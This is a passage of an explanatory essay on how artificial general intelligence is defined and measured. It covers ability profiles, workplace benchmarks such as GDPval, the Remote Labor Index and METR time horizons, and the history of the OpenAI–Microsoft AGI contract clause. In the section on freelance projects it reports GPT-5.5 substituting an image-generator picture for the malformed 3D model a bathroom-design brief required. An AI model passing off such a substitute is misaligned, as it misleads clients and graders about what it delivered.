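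Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's ordinary average, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues give. The machine with nine perfect scores and one zero would drop from 90% to a little under 40%, well below a machine that scored 60 on everything.

The case for a stricter average is that abilities depend on one another. People with poor working memory, for example, tend to reason less well because reasoning requires holding several facts in mind. Fourati also notes that human abilities are correlated, so a person with extreme gaps usually has serious difficulties in life. This is a good reason not to let excellent mathematics make up for missing memory, but a weaker reason to demand the same balance of a machine, which might hand its weakest task to another program.

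The coherence score also has the practical problem of being very sensitive to zeros. Fourati gives the example of a version of GPT-5 whose mark for memory storage rises from 0% to 30%, with nothing else changed. The ordinary average rises by three points, while the coherence score more than doubles, to about 55%. Fourati sees this as correctly reflecting a bottleneck, but it also means that an examiner who is slightly more generous on one test could double the result.

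The geometric mean is even less stable. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati reports 16% because his formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. If that number were a thousand times larger, it would still be only a tenth of one percent, but the geometric mean would be about 31%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice and would fall by only about two points without the tiny number.

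Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This comparison shows very little, because percentages on different tests have no common scale and specialised contest entries have since done very well on ARC-AGI-2.

### Ten scores and no total

Combining the marks always loses information, so one option is to keep them separate. Burnell and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team whose 2026 paper traced the history of the term, propose a cognitive profile that gives each mental ability its own score, compared with a sample of people. Three of them had also worked on *Levels of AGI*.

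They divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting distractions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still measure it throughout.

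To build a profile, researchers would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They would use questions that nobody had published or used in training, and an independent body would check both the questions and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample would represent the adult population, except that everyone in it would have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). For each faculty, the researchers would work out what percentage of these people the system outperformed and how uncertain that figure was.

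The comparison group affects a system's score as much as the questions do. A system that knows more law than nine adults in ten, but less than most lawyers, would do very well against this sample. But it would fall short of the Competent level in *Levels of AGI*, which would compare it with lawyers.

Burnell and colleagues published three illustrative profiles, all of imaginary systems. One has serious weaknesses, one is above the human median in all ten faculties, and one is above everyone in the sample in every faculty. DeepMind does not appear to have published a profile of a real system since then.

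They describe a system that is above the median in every faculty as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but this is true only of each faculty taken separately. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance that a given person was below a machine exactly at the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are related, so the real proportion would be larger, but still well under half. For the same reason, most people are not above the median in all ten faculties, and a typical adult would fail this standard.

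The problem nearly disappears at the 99th percentile. Even if the faculties were unrelated, a system at that level in each of the ten would equal or beat about 90% of people in all of them. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a profile, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

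A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. As ANALOGY showed with IQ puzzles, a test can be valid for people but not for machines. Psychologists often test working memory by reading out a list of digits and asking the person to repeat it backwards. This works because people can only do it by holding the digits in mind, but a few lines of code can reverse a million digits.

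Language models raise less obvious versions of this problem. People see the letters in a word, but a model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it may misspell a word it understands. Burnell and colleagues regard reading text directly as an easier version of human reading, because the model does not have to recognise letters by sight. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on a page.

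Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers must check whether human tests are suitable for machines before using them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this warning to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A century of work on IQ tests has produced procedures that different examiners can repeat with the same result, but it has not shown that the tests measure the same property in a machine as in a person, or that equal scores mean the same thing for two machines built differently.

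Aguilera Briones grades rival definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether people can test them, how much breadth they require, whether they take a clear position on autonomy, how precisely they state the standard to reach, and whether their rules stay stable over time. The definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Chollet both get high marks for testing, breadth and precision, and partial marks for autonomy and stability. *Levels of AGI* gets high marks for breadth and autonomy and partial marks for the rest, mainly because it doesn't include a test. OpenAI's Charter gets partial marks on all five.

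One person chose the criteria and assigned all the grades, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other people still need to try the method. The grades measure how well a definition could settle a public dispute, not whether it is right, so the Hendrycks definition can get a high mark for testability while its construct validity remains in doubt.

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as general only if it matches a well-educated adult across all ten abilities. People sometimes argue that AI is already general because it outperforms such an adult at many tasks, but that isn't enough under this definition. GPT-5 could beat most graduates at calculus and still be far from meeting it.

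Hendrycks and colleagues partly address the worry about validity by testing narrow abilities separately. On a broad task, a system can make up for a weakness with a strength, for example by drawing on a huge store of facts where a person would have to reason. Separate tests make that harder, but a machine could still pass one in a way the test's designers did not intend.

Burnell and colleagues give a more useful reply. They list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in any profile and want several tasks in different formats for every faculty. If a model reasons well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write out an answer, the multiple-choice test was measuring something narrower than reasoning. Even scores that are consistent may not predict anything outside the test. In theory, a system that plans badly should struggle with long projects, and one that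 misunderstands people should struggle with negotiations, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show this by experiment.

### Leaked answers and missing tests

Contamination is a separate problem. A model may have trained on the test questions or on very similar ones, and many of the best tests are public. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected that this had happened with its grid puzzles. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues prints sample questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and later models may well have trained on them.

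They defend the definition on the grounds that it describes the kinds of task a system must be able to do, rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write new examples. This makes it hard to cheat by memorising answers, but two examiners could write questions of different difficulty and give the same model different scores. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a common set of questions secret. They want an independent auditor because the public would otherwise have to trust whoever holds the questions, and because DeepMind builds some of the systems that would be tested.

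Several faculties have hardly any good tests to keep secret. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and a DeepMind colleague, Oran Kelly, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed in April, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

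An examiner could measure one part of metacognition by asking a model how likely it is to answer each question correctly, then comparing the predictions with the results. To test learning, the examiner could teach the model the rules of an invented language and check a week later what it remembered. Until such tests exist for every faculty, a profile would be blank in the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues found some of the worst weaknesses.

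Testing memory requires deciding what counts as part of the machine. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, much as ARC Prize now reports scores with and without preserved reasoning. They admit that tools can spoil a test. If a model looks up a historical date online, its answer doesn't show what it remembers. At a minimum, they require that the human participants have the same tools.

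GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage might therefore not apply to a system that saves notes and rereads them later. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so they would presumably count the notes. The fair comparison would then be with people who were allowed a notebook.

Burnell and colleagues do not think a cognitive profile, however good, can replace tests of real work. A profile might help explain why a system failed at a job, but anyone planning to use the system for that job still has to test it on that work first.

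## Can AGI be measured by the work a machine can do?

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for machines. To pass, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do. Until then, the share of those jobs it can do acceptably measures the field's progress. Nilsson had in mind a general system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for each one.

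This test is attractive because nobody has to define intelligence first. An employer, for example, already knows what well-kept accounts look like. But somebody still has to decide how to count jobs. A list of occupations gives actuaries and cashiers equal weight, although far more people work as cashiers. Trying out a machine in a whole job is also slow and risky, for example in a school, so researchers have built tests from parts of jobs.

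### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI defined AGI similarly in its 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition also mattered commercially, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Almost every phrase in the definition must be made more precise before anyone can use it to measure a system.

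An examiner could measure "highly autonomous" by how long a system works before a person has to step in, but working longer without help doesn't always produce better results. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, describes a demonstration in which two OpenAI models were asked to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Most employers would prefer Astra, although it needed a person sooner.

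The plural "systems" might allow a collection of specialists, each good at one kind of work. Enough narrow AI systems could then together count as AGI, which would make the word "general" pointless. Nilsson avoids this problem by proposing a single teachable system.

"Outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and the humans could be average workers or the best in their profession. A machine that writes a slightly worse report than a consultant might still outperform the consultant if its report costs a dollar. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, Greg Brockman says that customers want to know "the price per task", since a cheap model that needs dozens of retries can cost more than an expensive one.

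"Most" could mean most tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an office worker has five duties. Four of them together take one hour a day, and the fifth takes seven. A machine that can do only the first four can do 80% of the duties but only 12.5% of the hours of work.

The phrase "economically valuable" also causes a problem because automation lowers prices. For example, people in a simple economy might spend $500 on translation, $500 on plumbing, and nothing on anything else. If a machine learns to translate, and people then buy the same amount of translation for $10, the machine does half of the economically valuable work at the old prices but about 2% at the new prices. A definition that uses current prices can therefore become harder to meet each time a machine learns a new task.

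One solution is to fix a list of work at its original prices, as statisticians do when they track the cost of a basket of groceries. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of freelance projects. It counts each project at the human's price or the cost of the cheapest AI system that completed it, whichever is lower. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the total. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. If AI can do the first for $10 and the second only for $250, the client uses AI only for the first, the total falls from $1,000 to $910, and autoflation is 9%. A fixed list goes out of date, however, and clients in 2030 may want things that nobody was selling in 2025.

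It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work. Read literally, it does, since people pay plumbers and nurses. A language model would then need a very capable robot to count as AGI. Foresight Institute's *AI*, an older comment on robotics, doubted that any robot of its time could pass even the "Woz test", which involves making coffee in an unfamiliar house, "much less the full Nilsson Test". The main tests of AI at work leave out physical jobs, so even a perfect score would cover only part of the work the Charter literally describes.

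### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's closest attempt to test its own definition of AGI. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and within them the 44 occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and look up the international standards it must follow.

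For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Some graders may have guessed anyway, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* reports 83% for GPT-5.4. Since GPT-5.2 Pro won more than half of the comparisons outright, it already outperformed experienced professionals on most of these tasks.

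That does not satisfy the Charter, because the tasks are much more clearly defined than jobs. Each task is a single request with all the necessary background, and the system delivers its work once. It doesn't have to negotiate with a colleague, use a company's private software or find out that a manager wanted something different. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context.

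OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for Astra, even though Brockman presented the model as the start of the AGI era. TechRepublic called this odd, given the company's definition of AGI. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's test scores concludes that the published results do not show how well Astra performs across economically valuable work. The omission is not evidence that Astra did badly. An earlier model had already scored 83%, so the test may have had little room left to measure improvement.

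### Complete freelance projects

The results of the Remote Labor Index are very different. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and assembled 240 projects such as animated advertisements, floor plans, music arrangements and web games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100. The AI system gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as work at least as good as the freelancer's, and agreement between them is about 94%.

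At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These made up only 1.2% of the total price, so Manus mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones. Many of the tested agents' failures were basic. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. The first agents had an hour per project and few suitable programs, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% with more time and software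 than the first agents, which suggests that the models also improved.

GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals on 83% of GDPval tasks, but its successor, GPT-5.5, completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Both tests consist of economically valuable computer work. GDPval is mostly research, writing and office documents, which suit language models, while the freelance projects lean towards sound, video and 3D design. Anyone judging whether AI outperforms people at "most" work must first decide how much of each kind to include in the sample. Neither sample is representative of the whole economy. The freelance index also excludes tutoring, team projects and any other work that requires talking to the client, so even a perfect score would not show whether AI can do that work.

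The freelance projects also show why grading work is hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the deliverables, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, which called for a 3D bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model but submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of that model. A judge who never opened the 3D file could easily miss the substitution.

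### Astra's workplace scores

In place of GDPval, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced results on several newer tests of computer and professional work:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | Not reported |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | Not reported |

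The scores date from September 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra led on all three, and its result on AutomationBench was more than double Sol's. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

These percentages don't show what share of jobs Astra can finish. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access. With partial credit, a system that did seven of the ten steps in every expense claim could score 70% without completing any.

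The Agents' Last Exam figure probably includes partial credit too. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives Claude Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.0% and a mean score of 40.5%. OpenAI lists the same model at 48.7%, which is much closer to the mean score. At the hardest of the exam's three levels, most of the systems in the Executive Brief's earlier ranking had a pass rate of zero.

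### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the tasks an AI model can do by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and recorded which ones each model could do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model is usually several times faster than the human, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

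To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the chance of success is 80% at a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is roughly what METR first found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

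The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon in late 2025 as 4 hours and 49 minutes. At 80% success, its horizon was only 27 minutes, so the length of task a user could trust it with depended heavily on how often they could accept failure.

METR has since run short of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

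Longer horizons are also hard to compare with shorter ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

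Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for the machine, which is not the case across the whole range of remote work.

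### Twenty steps at 95%

The gap between the two horizons matters because jobs consist of many steps. Suppose a system gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of finishing a 20-step job without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance is at least 50% for jobs of up to 13 steps, but at least 80% only for jobs of up to four.

Self-correction changes the result a great deal, in either direction:

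| What happens to errors | Effective success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system corrects none | 95% | 36% |
| It corrects half of them | 97.5% | 60% |
| It corrects nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |
| It corrects half, but spoils 2% of its correct steps | 95.6% | 41% |

The last row describes a real danger. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI, cites evidence that asking models to reconsider their answers can turn correct ones into wrong ones. It also describes experiments in which early mistakes made later mistakes more likely in models that did not reason before answering. Qwen3, which did reason, was still fairly stable after 100 turns. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its freelance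 test also helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Errors may also be correlated because a system can do some jobs and not others. In an extreme case, it gets every step right in 95% of jobs and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of the jobs instead of 36%.

METR's data show something of both patterns. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. If they do, the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the 15 that METR measured, but 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR measured 27. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and its figures for Sonnet that month were about 55 minutes for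 the 50% horizon and 20 for the 80% horizon. A change of that size would not close the gap for Opus.

It would help explain this if a model can do some jobs but not others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those, whatever its average success rate.

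### From tasks to jobs to employment

A machine that does most of the tasks in a job may still be unable to do the job. METR compares its tasks to the work a new hire or outside contractor could do, since an experienced employee knows the project, the people and what went wrong last time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these benchmarks would change jobs without removing them, as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking it.

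Employment also depends on things that no capability test measures. Suppose AI takes over four-fifths of the labour in preparing a tax return. A firm then needs only a fifth of its staff if clients want the same number of returns, but all of them if lower prices bring in five times as many clients. Laws may also require a human signature, and firms may take years to reorganise. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, which is why they test models directly instead of waiting for employment figures.

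Employment can also fall before machines can do whole jobs, as may be happening in the freelance market. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one.

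For almost all of that period, the best agents could complete fewer than one in twenty of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Even without an agent that could do a whole project, clients could use a chatbot for part of the work, or decide that a cheaper freelancer with a chatbot was good enough. Other changes in those five years may explain some of the fall. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, describes demand as shifting and finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, but it is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's, since demand can fall for one kind of work while it grows for another.

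### Usefulness or intelligence?

Chollet's objection to measuring skill applies to all of these tests, since a system trained on every common office task might still fail at a new one. Conversely, a machine could learn unfamiliar subjects faster than any person and still earn nothing, because it was too expensive to run or because nobody would pay for what it discovered. OpenAI has used both ideas. Its Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans".

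The usual reply is that people need to know how useful a machine is. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, amistrongeryet argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job" rather than whether it can think. That is right for a government planning unemployment benefits or deciding what schools should teach. A worker replaced by a program is unemployed whether the program is brilliant or just well trained for that job.

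It is less convincing for other kinds of policy. A system that was very good at breaking into computers could be dangerous long before it could work as a receptionist. Even for employment policy, the difference between skill and general intelligence matters in the long run. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people could retrain for jobs that the calculator couldn't do, but an AI system with general abilities might be able to do the new jobs too.

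A work-based test could check for this by using jobs that did not exist when the developers trained the system. The examiner would give the machine the same training as a new human employee and check whether each could do the job properly after a month. No test now in use does this, although it would be close to what Nilsson wanted.

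## How have companies used the term?

Companies have used "AGI" as a research goal, a message to recruits and investors, a trigger in a contract and a claim about a product. A recruiting slogan can be vague, but a contract that takes rights away from one side when AGI arrives needs a way to decide when that has happened. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years. They changed how this would be decided at least twice, never published a full definition, and finally made their payments independent of whether AGI had arrived.

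### "Come build AGI"

When OpenAI started in 2015, it often had much less money to offer researchers than its competitors did. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), the interviewer asks Altman how the company still hired so many of the best. He replies, "The pitch was just come build AGI." He says the idea was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of people and left only the talented, original ones.

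That account is flattering to everyone who joined, and a pitch like this would select for belief in AGI at least as much as for talent. But the pitch plausibly worked, because five years earlier Demis Hassabis had struggled to say "AGI" on a stage, and people who already wanted to build it had few places to do so. The advantage can't have lasted, because by 2025 several rivals were making much the same offer.

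OpenAI also used AGI to explain why it needed so much money. The programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) collects public statements by OpenAI and Microsoft, beginning with OpenAI's announcement on 22 July 2019 that Microsoft was investing in it. OpenAI wrote that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". It thought that selling a product, the obvious way to pay for this, would change its focus, so it planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for turning them into products.

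### A licence that ended with AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and got a licence that would end when OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's website later explained that the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when that had happened, using the Charter's definition of AGI, and that the licence covered only technology developed before then.

OpenAI's stated reason was its mission to make AGI benefit everyone, which would be hard to do if one company already owned the right to sell it. For the same reason, OpenAI capped the profits its investors could receive, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Willison quotes a 2023 column in which Bloomberg's Matt Levine imagines the board paying investors their capped return and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. In his scenario, the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms.

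An early declaration of AGI would have favoured OpenAI, which could have kept its most valuable technology for itself or sold it to somebody else. Microsoft gained from each year of delay because it could keep selling increasingly capable systems that nobody had yet called AGI. OpenAI's board would make the decision, even though OpenAI stood to profit from it, and the Charter's loose definition gave the board wide discretion. In practice, OpenAI had a strong reason to wait because it relied on Microsoft's money and computers.

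### AGI as $100 billion in profits

OpenAI and Microsoft made a new agreement in 2023, when Microsoft greatly increased its investment. They did not disclose its terms, but in December 2024 the technology news site The Information described documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

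This makes more sense as a repayment condition than as the definition of intelligence in dollars that many people mocked. The figure was the amount the early investors were entitled to, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

The $100 billion profit threshold is a poor measure of AGI because profit depends on competition as well as ability. If five companies had equally good AGI, they might undercut one another until none of them could make $100 billion. An ordinary chatbot with a very successful advertising business might meet the threshold. The wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast future earnings, and the two companies would have had opposing incentives in making that forecast.

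OpenAI still stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late, but the new condition made an early declaration much harder. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and could no longer end the licence just by announcing a very capable model. It presumably accepted this in return for the larger investment.

### The expert panel

The terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October 2025 gave the final decision to outsiders. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Much less now depended on the answer:

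| Subject of the agreement | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | No longer exclusive, but still valid through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| The share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft | Would end when the panel verified AGI |
| The exclusive right of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | Would end |
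| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Would end when OpenAI declared AGI |

An early declaration still favoured OpenAI, mainly because of the revenue share. Microsoft stood to lose less than before because it would keep the models, including any built after AGI, and now owned about 27% of OpenAI. If verification had saved OpenAI a $1 billion payment, Microsoft would have lost that income, but its stake in OpenAI would have reduced the net loss to roughly $730 million. A declaration would also have helped Microsoft slightly by ending the limits on its computing power.

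OpenAI submitted to a panel and gained more freedom to raise capital in exchange. Fortune reported that the agreement lifted a restriction dating back to the 2019 partnership.

Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel protected Microsoft from a premature announcement, though it was unclear how well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* notes that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. It also describes as ironic the fact that both chief executives had dismissed the idea of AGI earlier that year. In February, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that claiming an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

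The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, since both men were already running their companies when they made the 2019 deal. But the term now had legal consequences regardless of their later doubts about it, and those doubts were a good reason to let other people decide.

### The end of the trigger

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison also quotes, the companies said they had changed neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, so their incentives also stayed the same. Neither company had published the definition, so the public could not tell from the statement whether it still involved $100 billion.

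Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement in matching statements. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI could now license them to other companies too.

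Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, explains that OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud provider. This was valuable to OpenAI because it already had deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft received income that no panel could cut off.

Neither statement explicitly said that the AGI clause was gone. Willison and the news site The Verge inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The amount OpenAI owes Microsoft no longer depends on whether or when OpenAI declares AGI.

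### Three statements in six days

Altman, Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all spoke publicly about AGI between 1 and 6 September 2026.

Altman spoke first, in Sources' podcast *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, released two days before Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* quotes him as calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". But he thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When asked how significant it would be to declare AGI, he said it wouldn't matter. He added that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI.

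Altman, who called AGI a marketing term, was readier to use it with customers. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that he told important clients at a preview of Astra that he expected it to be the first model to invent important new things. "That's a very AGI-like thing," he said. This is a clear example of AGI used as a product claim.

Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the official announcement, saying that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought AI would cross most people's threshold somewhere among several models: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but he admitted that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

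Brockman made that remark after the interviewer asked whether giving these systems fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable. He replied that this was the central problem of the AGI era, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. He used the term partly to say that the company's responsibilities had grown.

At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the technology site The New Stack, as quoted by Siegler. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026)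 quotes him from the Washington Post as saying "I think we're there", although he left readers to decide for themselves.

News outlets disagreed about whether the claim was OpenAI's or Brockman's. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed it to the company, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view. Horne's version fits the evidence better. Brockman did not say yes when asked directly. The Stratechery interviewer found OpenAI's written announcement "very matter of fact" and full of practical uses, and the launch materials that Franzen saw promoted Astra as "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI still got headlines about AGI without having to defend a formal claim.

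Huang made the plainest statement, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he began the post by noting that Astra had trained on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had used more than 100,000 of them, and Huang said another 400,000 would soon come online.

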